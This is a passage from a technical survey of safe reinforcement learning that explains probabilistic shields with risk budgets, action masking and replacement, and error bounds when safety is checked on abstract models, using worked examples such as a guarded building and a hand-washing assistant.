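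| Hasty actions taken | Total probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Two | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

The agent may therefore be hasty once but not twice. At both places, the shield of Jansen and colleagues compares a risk of 0.19 for the hasty action with 0.1 for the careful one. If δ is at most about 0.53, the shield allows the hasty action at both places and the agent exceeds the limit. If δ is higher, it allows neither hasty action. To allow one hasty action but not two, a shield must record what the agent did at the first place.

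### Carrying a budget from step to step

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a number q to the agent's state. It is the probability of failure that the agent may still use up from that point on, and it starts at the overall limit p. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the budget q(s′) that it will have in each possible next state s′. The choice must meet two conditions:

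Σ T(s,a,s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, summing over all s′

q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve from s′. The first condition stops the average budget from rising. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within its remaining budget. A hazard has β = 1, so reaching one uses a full unit of budget. Since the average budget can't rise above its starting value p, the agent reaches a hazard with probability at most p.

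In the three-place example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it is hasty at the first place, it fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on with budget q′. The first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.2, so q′ can be at most 0.111. Being hasty again would require a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent is careful at the first place, it still has a budget of 0.2 at the second and may be hasty there.

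The agent can also use up the remaining budget by sometimes choosing the hasty action at random. With a budget of 0.111 at the second place, it may be hasty about 12% of the time, which brings the total probability of failure to exactly 0.2. The robot with the risky shortcut would be limited in the same way. With an overall budget of 10%, it could take the shortcut six times, for a total risk of 8.7%, but a seventh trip would raise the total to just over 10%.

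Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the agent can run under this shield stays within the limit, during and after training. The best policy within the shield also earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided β is exact. In practice, a program approximates β iteratively. The standard method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early could make a state look safer than it is. The researchers therefore used a method that also gives an upper bound.

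The tests covered six tasks, with permitted failure probabilities from 0.1% to 5%. In one, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava, where 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The shortest route was too dangerous for the 1% limit, so the agent had to find a route over a bridge. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six tasks. Two standard algorithms for constrained problems also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but they earned much less reward. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it had the exact probabilities of everything relevant to safety from the start.

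*ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to agents without a known model. It also attaches a risk budget to each state, but measures that budget in expected discounted cost. Its two conditions hold only approximately.

### What the agent would have done elsewhere

A budget shield needs an agent that plans how to divide the budget. Heck and colleagues studied whether a shield could work without this planning, using only the history so far and the agent's proposed action. They proved that such a shield can't guarantee a probabilistic limit without interfering with some acceptable policies.

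Their proof uses a small example in which the agent enters a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has one harmless action and one fatal action, and the permitted probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in just one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. Blocking the action interferes with the first acceptable policy. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the second acceptable policy. The correct decision depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the history doesn't show.

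The budget shield avoids this problem because the agent must assign a budget to each room before it knows which one it will land in. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. If it assigns 0.5 to each, it can take the fatal action half the time in either room.

For agents that make no such commitments, Heck and colleagues propose several shields:

- The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk on the path the agent has taken and assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it can allow unacceptable ones.
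- The pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour everywhere else. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it allowed no more actions than a shield that permits only the safest ones.
- A saturated shield guarantees the limit and allows so much that permitting any further policy would break it. In the example, it could allow the fatal action in the left room and always block it in the right.

The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and gradually builds towards a saturated shield. After each episode, a program checks each choice the agent proposed and adds it to the permitted set if the whole shield would still meet the limit. The agent therefore can't use a newly proposed choice until the next episode. Adding choices during an episode could break the guarantee, even if the shield is safe after each addition. In tests, these shields were much less restrictive than the other safe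 ones, but they can need a large record of past choices. A version that ignores the history needs less data.

### Large models and many agents

Methods with stronger guarantees still use smaller models. Jansen and colleagues handled a Pac-Man model with about 10¹² states, but they looked only ten steps ahead and gave no guarantee for the whole game. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guaranteed a 1% limit over games of up to 1,000 steps, with one ghost and a safety model of just over 100,000 states.

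*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget shield to environments with infinitely many states, provided that a finite abstraction covers everything relevant to safety. The extended shield also works when engineers know only a range for each probability, for example one estimated from data. If a step has a 1% to 3% chance of a fall, the shield deducts 3% from the budget. The paper proves that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit for all probabilities in those ranges.

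Its guarantee about reward also requires each sequence of abstract states and actions to correspond to only one possible sequence of ground states. Otherwise, a policy might be safe only because it reacts to details the abstraction leaves out, and the shield could not confirm that the policy is safe.

Other moving agents make a model grow quickly, because it has to include every combination of their positions. Jansen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the risk from each ghost separately and then combining the results. If two ghosts pose independent risks of 3% and 4%, the combined risk is 0.03 + 0.04 − 0.03 × 0.04, or about 6.9%. This shortcut can understate the risk, since the best way to escape one ghost may lead to another.

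The ghosts also follow fixed patterns of behaviour. When several agents learn or pursue their own goals, the shield has to allow for how they might respond to one another. Shields for several agents exist, but Heck and colleagues treat them as a separate line of research from their own guarantees. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plan to extend robust shielding to stochastic games, in which several parties choose actions.

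## Does restricting the agent make it explore less and learn faster?

Restricting the agent did not consistently shorten training in the two tasks on which Mason and colleagues tested ARL, even though it left the agent fewer actions to try. In the guarded building, the restricted agents trained for one two-hundredth as many episodes as the unrestricted agent. In the other task, a simulated system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands, the restricted agents needed more episodes, possibly a hundred times more.

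"Exploring less" can refer to four different quantities:

- how many state-action pairs the agent may choose from
- how many of those pairs it tries
- how often it acts at random, which is the exploration rate ε
- how many episodes it needs to learn a good policy

Reward shaping changes which state-action pairs the agent tries but leaves every pair available. Deleting an action reduces the number of available pairs but doesn't change the exploration rate ε. Suppose a robot with ε = 0.1 stands at the stairwell doorway, where the engineer has deleted one of its four moves. It still acts at random on 10% of its visits, but it randomly picks each of the remaining three moves on about 3.3% of visits instead of 2.5%.

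### What one closed doorway removes

Deleting a few actions can make many more pairs unavailable. In the guarded building, the agent can reach rooms C and E only through the doorway from hall B to room C. If the engineer deletes the moves through that doorway, the agent can no longer reach either room or flags C, E and F.

With the doorway closed, 5 of the 7 places and 3 of the 6 flags remain, so the abstract model shrinks from 448 states to at most 5 × 2³ = 40. Losing the flags reduces the number of states more than losing the floor space does. It divides the 14,976 ground states by at least eight, leaving at most 1,872 before subtracting the squares in rooms C and E. With four moves per square, the number of state-action pairs falls from 59,904 to at most 7,488.

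A full abstract policy removes more, because it also fixes the order of the rooms. On the route that matches policy C, the agent fetches flag D, then C, then E and F. If it picks up every flag before moving on, it encounters only 6 of the 64 combinations.

### Why fewer pairs should mean fewer episodes

Sample complexity is the amount of experience an agent needs before it does nearly as well as the best policy. For an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, as in basic Q-learning, the experience required by general guarantees grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs, because trying one pair gives no information about another. In the bound by Efroni and colleagues on overspending a cost budget, the number of episodes needed to bring the average overspend below a given level is also proportional to the number of states. With an eighth of the states, an eighth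 of the episodes is enough, other things being equal.

The doorway cameras show why each pair needs many tries. At the door to room C, the risk of capture is 5% at the hidden spot and 10% in partial view. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the agent must cross at each spot about 220 times. It must then start again for every other flag combination, since picking up a flag puts it in a new set of states. An unrestricted agent may enter room C with up to 64 different combinations, while the route that matches policy C requires only one.

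These bounds describe how much experience is enough in the worst case, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that an agent will learn faster. A rough formula shows what else matters:

episodes needed ≈ (pairs to learn × tries per pair) / useful tries per episode

Restriction reduces the number of pairs to learn, but it can also reduce the number of useful tries in each episode.

### A 200-fold difference with two causes

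In the guarded building, Mason and colleagues trained the unrestricted agent for 20 million episodes with ε = 0.8. Runs of more than a billion episodes didn't improve the result. The restricted agents trained for 100,000 episodes, with ε starting at 0.6 and falling to zero.

Mason attributes the slow learning to the cameras. The three spots in each doorway differ only slightly in risk, and captures are rare at all of them, so the agent needs many crossings to tell them apart. It also gets less practice at doorways late in a mission, because a camera has often caught it by then. For example, an agent that makes its first three guarded crossings (into room C, into room E and back out) in direct view has only a 53% chance of reaching the fourth. The abstract policy leaves fewer doorways to learn and fixes the order in which the agent passes through them.

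This is a convincing reason for restriction to help, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. The researchers set ε by hand and gave the restricted agents a lower value because they had less to explore. That alone can make a large difference. With four moves and ε = 0.8, the agent takes its best-rated move 40% of the time, so it makes ten such moves in a row about once in 9,500 attempts. With ε = 0.6, it takes that move 55% of the time and makes ten in a row about once in 400 attempts. Once ε reaches zero, it does so every time. Q-learning can also learn from imperfect attempts, but an agent that often strays from a long route rarely gets to practise the end of it.

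Mason's later experiments also suggest that ε matters. When he started restricted agents with estimates from earlier training, they did best with ε lowered from 0.6 to 0.5 and a lower learning rate. With the original settings, the agents tended to explore more instead of using these estimates.

The factor of 200 could also understate the time saved, since the unrestricted agent never finished learning. The five runs of each experiment help show that the results are repeatable, but more runs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two causes. Separating them would require training an unrestricted agent with the lower, falling ε, or a restricted one with ε = 0.8.

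### Learning when to speak

The hand-washing task avoids this problem because every agent used ε = 0.5 throughout. The simulated person has to turn on the tap, apply soap, wet their hands, rinse and dry them, but may repeat a step or do one at the wrong time. When the person gets stuck, the system can give a spoken prompt or call the caregiver. Prompts vary in the voice's gender, volume and sternness, and the agent has to learn which styles help the person most.

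Each prompt costs 1 point because too many are stressful. Calling the caregiver costs 300, and finishing the task earns 500. Mason and colleagues also wanted the caregiver to see the person regularly, about once every one to four days. At five hand-washings a day, that means calling the caregiver with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 each time:

P≥0.05 [ F m = MAX_MISTAKES ]

P≤0.2 [ F m = MAX_MISTAKES ]

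Here m is the number of mistakes so far, and MAX_MISTAKES is the number at which the system calls the caregiver.

The reward alone doesn't lead to this behaviour, because even a long series of prompts usually lowers the reward much less than one call. An unrestricted agent therefore learns to keep prompting and almost never call. An abstract policy prevents this by setting, for each stage of the task, how many mistakes the person must make before the system may give a prompt. Of 10,000 random abstract policies, 786 met both limits, and Mason and colleagues chose three for training.

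The unrestricted agent needed 1 million episodes. The restricted agents needed more, and the published learning curves run to 100 million. Mason and colleagues explain that the abstract policies withheld prompts in many states, which delayed the agents' learning about prompt styles. In one example under policy C, the person made nine mistakes but heard only one prompt before the system called the caregiver, so the agent could learn about only that prompt from the whole episode.

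The table shows the final results, along with those of two of the other safe-learning methods Mason tried on the same task. The level of distress is the average number of prompts per hand-washing.

| Agent | Probability of calling the caregiver | Distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| ARL, policy A | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| ARL, policy B | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| ARL, policy C | 0.18 | 1.38 |
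| Risk-sensitive, k ≈ 0.879 | 0.18 | 7.01 |
| Worst-case criterion | 1 | 0 |

The ARL agents met the requirement and matched the model checker's figures, except for policy C, whose predicted probability was 0.17. Mason and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete learning. The risk-sensitive agent also met the requirement but gave several times as many prompts. Mason thinks it called the caregiver only because its estimates were still changing when training stopped.

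Restriction also reduced the number of available pairs in this task, yet learning took longer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The final restricted policies gave only about four to six times fewer prompts than the unrestricted one, which doesn't by itself explain a hundredfold increase. Mason later trained restricted agents on versions of the task with slightly different probabilities and costs. Those learning curves cover 1 million episodes, and all 30 trials ended with a policy that met the requirement. The agents that took 100 million episodes may therefore have reached acceptable behaviour much earlier and spent the remaining time perfecting their choice of prompts.

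The unrestricted agent also had an easier task. It needed 1 million episodes to learn a policy that broke the owners' requirement, so its training time doesn't show how quickly an agent could have learned an acceptable policy.

### What happens to a blocked action

ARL removes forbidden actions in advance, while a post-posed shield changes an unsafe action after the agent proposes it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of handling unsafe actions: removing them in advance (masking), replacing them with safe ones (replacement), and moving them to the nearest safe action (projection).

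Each treatment changes what the agent explores. Suppose a robot's policy is to go east with probability 0.4, north with 0.3, south with 0.2 and west with 0.1, and the safety model blocks east:

| Treatment of "east" | North | South | West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Replacement with a random safe move | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Replacement with a fixed move, here west | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

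Removing unsafe moves preserves the robot's relative preferences among the safe ones. Replacing unsafe moves with random safe ones makes those preferences more even, so the robot explores more, while replacing them with a fixed safe move makes it repeat that move.

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds but may not for compass directions. If a robot picks a speed at random between 0 and 2 metres per second and the safe limit is 1, projection lowers every faster choice to 1. Half of the robot's experience then comes from the edge of the safe range.

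With replacement and projection, the designer must also decide which action to record the result under. Suppose the robot proposes east and the shield sends it north. If the agent records the result under "east", it learns to value the blocked move as highly as the safe one and has no reason to stop proposing it. It can instead record the result under "north", the action it took. This suits algorithms such as Q-learning that can learn from actions their own policy didn't choose, but it can work poorly for those that can't. The agent can also record the result under "east" with a penalty, so that it learns to avoid proposals the shield will reject.

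Removal avoids this problem, but the maximum over next actions in the Q-learning update must cover only the permitted ones. Otherwise, a blocked action might keep its starting estimate of zero while the permitted actions' estimates fall below zero. The agent would then plan as if it could take the blocked action, and no experience would correct that error.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three treatments on two simulated control tasks, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. In the harder task, a drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hold its position despite random disturbances. All three treatments kept the drone safe, while unprotected agents still broke the safety limits after their learning had settled. Agents with random replacement earned the most reward on average. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and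 the penalized agents did better than the average unprotected agent. They also triggered fewer interventions, so a penalty may help an agent under a post-posed shield learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

These results don't show that replacement is better in general. The version of removal for continuous actions required the safe range to be centred on the full range, which can exclude many safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues also cite an earlier driving study in which agents learned slightly faster with removal than with projection.

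Krasowski's doctoral thesis, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that agents restricted to verified actions typically learned about as fast as, or faster than, agents given the safety rules only through the reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shielded agents (2025) earned high rewards, but this is weaker evidence because their shield had exact information about the risks from the start.

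### Useless regions and informative ones

Restriction speeds up learning when it removes places and actions that a good policy doesn't need. In the guarded building, restriction meant the agent didn't have to learn about doorways it would never use. On AlwaysSafe's cliff task, the cost limit kept the agent away from an area where the reward was poor anyway.

Restriction slows learning when it removes chances to practise something the final policy still has to do well. The hand-washing agents still had to choose good prompts but could give very few. An engineer can sometimes predict this before training, when the model checker calculates the expected distress under each abstract policy. In this task, that figure is also the number of prompts the agent can learn from per episode. Krasowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the safety check can approve only one or a few actions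 in each state, so the agent has too little to compare and can't learn properly.

The agent also gathers no evidence about the coarse model's accuracy in closed regions. Suppose the model gives the hidden spot at room A's doorway a 30% risk of capture when the true figure is 6%. The chosen policy will probably keep the agent out of room A, so the agent will never find the error. If the model instead puts the risk at 1%, the policy may send the agent through, and captures will reveal the error.

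Mason saw signs of this when he deliberately put errors into both coarse models and let the agents' experience correct them. In the hand-washing task, where the agent could still reach every stage, one round of corrections was enough in all 30 trials. In the guarded building, 26 trials ended with an acceptable policy, but 10 of them needed two or three rounds. Mason attributes the extra rounds to the restrictions, which had kept the agent out of some areas during the first round, so that it found the errors there only after a revised policy let it in. Adaptive shields, which update their safety model during training, have the same problem wherever they keep an action blocked. An error that makes a closed region look too dangerous can therefore last indefinitely, and the agent may keep missing a flag that it could collect at an acceptable risk.

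## When does safety in the coarse model imply safety in the real environment?

Using a model of the guarded building with 448 abstract states, PRISM calculated that an agent following policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.90. Whether this probability also holds for a robot walking across the building's 234 squares depends on how the abstract states relate to the ground states they replace.

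A safety guarantee can carry over from the coarse model to the real environment for three kinds of abstraction. In an exact abstraction, all the ground states in a group behave alike in every respect that matters for safety. In an approximate abstraction, they behave nearly alike, and a theorem bounds the resulting error. A conservative abstraction may group states that behave quite differently, but its model includes every outcome that any of them could produce.

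### Groups whose members behave alike

Computer scientists call the exact relation bisimulation. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define it for Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once a policy has fixed the actions. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions:

- They have the same labels, such as "goal" or "hazard".
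- For every group C, the probability of moving from s into C equals the probability of moving from t into C.

In an MDP, the second condition must hold for every action. The two states may lead to different squares of the next room, as long as they have the same total probability of reaching each room.

Merging each group into a single state then leaves the model checker's results unchanged. A PCTL formula such as P≥0.75 [ F goal ] is true in the merged model exactly when it is true in the original, so the engineer needs no safety margin. Model checkers often shrink their models this way to save time.

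When the only question is whether a camera will catch the agent, leaving the flags out of the guarded building's state is an exact abstraction of this kind. It reduces 14,976 states to 234.

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman defined a similar condition called model irrelevance, under which merged states must also have equal rewards. Simão and colleagues adapted it for AlwaysSafe by replacing rewards with costs. They refer to 2003 work by Givan and colleagues for groupings more compact than those they get by dropping variables.

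Even if the abstraction is exact, a safety check on one abstract policy applies only to agents that follow that policy. An agent that acts differently in two merged states is following a policy that nobody checked, which is why AlwaysSafe tests its ground policies separately.

Exact equality is also fragile. Spork and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. If a worn tile makes the robot slip one extra time per million steps, that square needs its own group. Measured probabilities almost never match exactly, so engineers have to argue for exact equality from the structure of the task, as with the flags.

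The condition is also stricter than necessary for a fixed policy, because a grouping that fails it may still give the right risk. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give an example that can be adapted to a robot in two corridors. In the first corridor, the robot walks to a fork, where chance sends it to the stairwell or the exit with equal probability. In the second, chance picks one of two passages at the entrance, and each passage leads to only one of those places. The risk of reaching the stairwell is 50% from either entrance, but the entrances are not bisimilar, because after one step the risk is still 50% in the first corridor and is either 0% or 100% in the second.

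### Why an average is not enough

The floor plan of rooms is not a bisimulation, because its risk of 0.02 for a step east in the lobby is an average over squares where the step is fatal and squares where it is harmless. Mason and colleagues define a weight for each ground state that depends on how often the agent is expected to be there when it is in the group. With the right weights, the average is correct for one step, but the weights may be wrong after that step.

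Suppose a robot starts on a random square of the 10-by-10 lobby and always moves east. The average risk of 0.02 is correct for its first step. If the model applies the same risk at every step, it gives the robot an 18% chance of falling within 10 steps and a 98% chance within 200. In the real lobby, the robot falls within 10 steps if it starts in one of the two rows that lead to the doorway, and otherwise it never falls, so its true risk is 20% over either period. If it starts in one of those two rows, its risk over 10 steps is 100%, but the model still gives 18%.

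The error arises because the robot's position changes. After ten steps, every robot still in the lobby is against the east wall, where another step east does nothing.

Learning changes the weights too. At the doorway to room B, a camera detects the agent with probability 0.15 in full view, 0.10 in partial view and 0.05 at the hidden spot. Consider three stages of training:

| Share of crossings in full view, partial view, hidden | Average risk per crossing |
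| --- | --- |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.125 |
| One third each | 0.10 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.05 |

An engineer who builds the model from recordings of a trained agent will get a risk of 0.05, but the next agent to start training in the same building may face more than twice that risk. No fixed set of weights can be right throughout training, because training changes where the agent goes.

Averaging does little harm if the members of a group are all close to one another, because every choice of weights gives nearly the same result. How close they must be depends on how long the agent acts.

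### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If two doorways differ only in detection risk, 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other, the distance between their outcome distributions is 0.10.

Suppose an agent follows an abstract policy and, from every ground state, its probability distribution over the next group is within total variation distance e of the abstract model's. Suppose also that each group contains either only hazards or no hazards. Let p_k(s) be the true probability of reaching a hazard within k steps from s, and let p̄_k(s̄) be the probability in the abstract model from s̄, the group containing s. When k = 0, both probabilities are 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, so the error is zero.

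For one more step from a state that is not a hazard, the error has two parts:

p_{k+1}(s) − p̄_{k+1}(s̄) = Σ T(s,a,s′) · [p_k(s′) − p̄_k(φ(s′))] + Σ [T_φ(s,a,s̄′) − T̄(s̄,a,s̄′)] · p̄_k(s̄′)

Here s̄ = φ(s), and T_φ(s,a,s̄′) is the total probability of moving from s into the group s̄′. The first sum runs over ground states and is an average of the errors for k steps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The second runs over groups. It is at most e, because p̄_k always lies between 0 and 1 and the two distributions differ by at most e. Each step therefore adds at most e, and after H steps

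error ≤ H · e

With a per-step error of e = 0.001 and a horizon of H = 200 steps, the total error can reach 0.2, so a risk that the model checker computes as 5% could be 25%. To keep the total error within one percentage point over 200 steps, e has to be at most 0.00005.

Bian and Abate prove a slightly sharper bound, 1 − (1 − e)^H, by running the two models side by side and pairing their random outcomes so that the outcomes agree at each step with probability at least 1 − e. For the same numbers, this bound is 0.181, so the true risk is at most about 23%. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, the agent is safe forever in one state, but in a nearly identical state it has a small chance of reaching the target at every step. Similarly, if an engineer omits a 0.1% per-step risk of slipping into the stairwell from the model, the coarse risk is zero but the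 true risk after 200 steps is 18%.

The same derivation works for average cost, a case that Simão and colleagues left to future work. Suppose merged states have equal costs, and no step costs more than 1. An error with k steps left can change the total cost by at most k, so the average total cost over an episode of H steps is off by at most e · H(H − 1)/2. For a 15-step episode and e = 0.001, this is 0.105. If the budget is 2, an engineer could allow for this error by planning with a budget of 1.895.

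In both bounds, H is the number of decisions in the abstract model. If those decisions are options such as "go to room B", a mission may need only six or eight of them. But the error for each option is usually larger, because it includes everything that can go wrong on the way.

### Missions without a time limit

As H grows, the sharper bound approaches 1 and no longer rules out any error. The true error can become that large. Spork and colleagues give an example with three states that are nearly identical at each step, but whose probabilities of eventually reaching the target are 0, ½ and 1.

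In each of three waiting rooms, a robot stays put with probability 0.999 per step. When it leaves, it always takes a safe exit in the first room, always falls down the stairs in the second, and does either with equal probability in the third. The probability of any outcome of a single step differs by at most 0.001 between rooms, but the robot's chance of eventually falling is 0% in the first room, 100% in the second and 50% in the third.

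Spork and colleagues describe a bound that avoids this problem, based on earlier work by Haesaert and colleagues. It replaces the time limit H by the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, meaning that the agent has reached the hazard or can no longer reach it:

error ≤ e · E[N]

If missions take 40 steps on average and e = 0.001, the error is at most 0.04, so if the calculated risk is 5%, the real risk is at most 9%. Some missions may last much longer without affecting this bound. The engineer can calculate the average mission length, E[N], from the abstract model.

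The bound applies only if the hazard is still reachable from all of the merged states or from none of them, so the harmless waiting room can't be merged with the other two. The two remaining rooms differ by 0.0005 per step, and the robot stays for 1,000 steps on average. The bound is therefore 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, which is exactly the difference between their risks.

### Neighbours that add up to strangers

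These bounds help only if e limits the difference between any two states in a group. Suppose a corridor has 11 squares, and the chance of slipping into the stairwell rises from 0 on the first square to 1 on the last in steps of 0.1. If an engineer keeps merging neighbouring squares because they differ by only 0.1, the whole corridor ends up in one group, even though slipping is impossible on the first square and certain on the last.

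Some published definitions of approximate bisimulation allow a version of this mistake because they compare two states only by their probabilities of moving into a chain of similar states as a whole. Bian and Abate show that two states can therefore count as similar even when one leads to the harmless end of the chain and the other to the fatal end, so that their risks within two steps are 0 and 1. With a long enough chain, this can happen at any tolerance above zero.

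One method compares every pair of states within a group. The two states must have the same labels, and their probability distributions over the next group must differ by at most e in total variation. An engineer can then use any member's probabilities for the whole group, or a weighted average of the members' probabilities, since that average is also within e of every member.

Bian and Abate tried this on a simple weather model whose state is whether it is raining and the humidity, which can be any number from 0 to 1. They divided the humidity into 1,000 bands. When the first day was dry with a humidity of 0.5, the coarse model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The exact value is 0.365845, so the error was about 0.0004.

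The example suits the method because the chance of rain changes gradually with the humidity. In systems like this, the engineer can make e as small as she wants by using narrower bands. Narrowing the groups doesn't work at the top of a staircase, where two adjacent squares can have risks of 0 and 1, so the border between groups has to follow the edge.

Finding good groups is also hard. A state t may be close enough to both s and u to be merged with either, while s and u are too far apart to share a group, so no single grouping is best. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two states can belong together in some valid grouping is NP-complete. Bian and Abate cite an algorithm that only lists which pairs of states are similar, without forming groups, and its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of states. For the guarded building's 14,976 ground states, that means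 on the order of 10²⁹ operations. Both tasks also require the ground transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have when it starts learning.

### The doorway before and after learning

In ARL's model, which uses the hidden-spot risks, the agent enters and leaves room B undetected with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If it crosses in full view both times, the probability is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, below the required 0.75.

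The gap of 0.18 is close to the theoretical maximum. Each of the two crossings has an error of e = 0.10, so the simple bound is 0.20 and the sharper one is 0.19.

The next table extends the calculation to the three abstract policies that Mason and colleagues selected, using the routes that match their figures. It shows the probability of reaching the goal if the agent makes each crossing once in each direction:

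| Abstract policy | All crossings hidden | One in partial view, the rest hidden | All in partial view | All in full view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.72 or 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Policy A meets the requirement even if the agent never finds the hidden spots, as long as it stays out of full view. Under policy C, a single crossing at the second-best spot breaks the requirement. Policy C earns the most reward but tolerates imperfect learning the least. A user comparing policies by verified probability and reward would not see this difference in tolerance.

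An agent in training can do worse than the full-view column indicates. ARL's rule doesn't stop the agent from leaving room B before it finds the flag, and it then has to go back in. With four crossings in full view, its chance of avoiding the camera falls to 0.85⁴, or about 52%. It may also wander until the episode ends without reaching the goal.

Mason and colleagues acknowledge that ARL's guarantee applies only after learning. Even a small shortfall in learning can cause the agent to break a limit if its policy was verified close to that limit. Under policy C, the hand-washing agent's probability of calling the caregiver was 0.01 higher than the verified value. The same excess would have broken the limit of 0.2 if the policy had been verified at 0.195.

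### Allowing for every outcome

An engineer can make the guarantee hold during learning by planning for the worst spot in each doorway. This approach uses a conservative abstraction, or over-approximation, whose model includes every outcome possible from any ground state in a group, and usually some impossible ones.

Formally, this is a simulation relation, in which the abstract model has a matching step for every step the real system can take. If no sequence of steps in the abstract model leads to a hazard, then none in the real system does either. The real system may be safe even when the model contains a dangerous sequence, because that sequence may include a step from a square the robot could not have reached. The water-tank shield relies on this relation, using a model in which an open valve can raise the level by anything from 0 to 2 litres.

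With probabilities, the model gives a range for each transition instead of a single number. For the door to room B, the range of detection risks is 0.05 to 0.15. The engineer then treats planning as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks the most harmful probabilities within the ranges. The lowest risk r̂ that the agent can guarantee satisfies

r̂(s̄) = min over a of [ max over permitted T̂ of Σ T̂(s̄,a,s̄′) · r̂(s̄′) ]

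with r̂ = 1 in every hazard. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on robust shielding, show that a program doesn't have to solve this equation exactly. Any set of values between 0 and 1 works as a safe upper bound if it is 1 in the hazards and, in every other state, at least as large as the right-hand side calculated from those same values. An approximation that errs on the high side therefore costs the agent some freedom, but the guarantee still holds.

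Their ranges represent uncertainty about the probabilities, not differences between merged states. The theorem still requires all states in a group to have the same labels, the same available actions and the same set of possible probabilities for moving to each group. An engineer who wants to merge unlike squares first has to widen every square's range until it covers the whole group, and label the whole group a hazard if any square in it is one.

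### What caution can cost

In the guarded building, planning for full view at every camera would rule out all of ARL's candidate policies. The agent would survive a round trip to room A with probability 0.82² = 0.67, and to room B or C with probability 0.72, both below 0.75. That leaves only flag D and the goal, which give a reward of 2, but the owners' formula requires more than 2.

An agent could avoid this problem by varying its route. If it fetched flag B on nine out of ten missions, it would reach the goal with probability just over 0.75 and earn about 2.5 on average, even if it always crossed in full view. ARL's search excludes such mixed policies.

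Merging squares can also remove a route that carries no risk at all. In this grid, the only way past a pit is a corridor one square wide:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | start | free | pit | pit | free | free |
| **B** | free | free | pit | pit | free | free |
| **C** | free | free | pit | pit | free | free |
| **D** | free | free | free | free | free | goal |

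A robot whose moves always succeed can reach the goal in eight moves by walking down to row D and then east. If the engineer merges the 24 squares into six 2-by-2 blocks, each an abstract state, the corridor squares D3 and D4 share a block with the pit squares C3 and C4. A conservative model has to count that whole block as a pit, so the model contains no safe route to the goal. The robot is safe, but it can never leave the eight squares on the left.

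To reopen the corridor, the engineer has to split both this block and the one to its left by row. The left block contains C1, C2, D1 and D2, and a step east from C2 leads into the pit. An equal-weight average would put the risk of a fall at 25%, but the conservative model allows for 100% and blocks the move. After the split, moving east from the group containing D1 and D2 leads either to the other square in the group or into the corridor, never into the pit. Eight abstract states are therefore enough for a safe route, as long as the borders between them follow the edge of the pit.

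The finer model still can't guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. A step east from D1 leads to D2, which is in the same group, so the model also allows the robot to step east forever without leaving the group. The real robot would leave after two steps at most. An option such as "go east until you leave this group" solves the problem if the engineer knows it will always end. Conservative models are therefore better for proving that something bad never happens than for proving that the agent will finish its task.

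### Guarantees by method

The next table lists limits on average cost first, then limits on the probability of failure, and then rules that cover entire runs. In the timing column, "throughout" means the guarantee applies to every policy the agent runs, during and after training.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | When it holds | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues | Total overspend across all episodes | During learning, but not in each episode; probability at least 1 − δ | A finite number of states and actions |
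| AlwaysSafe, by Simão and colleagues | Average cost per episode | Throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ | An exact abstract model; merged states with equal costs and equal chances of moving to each group |
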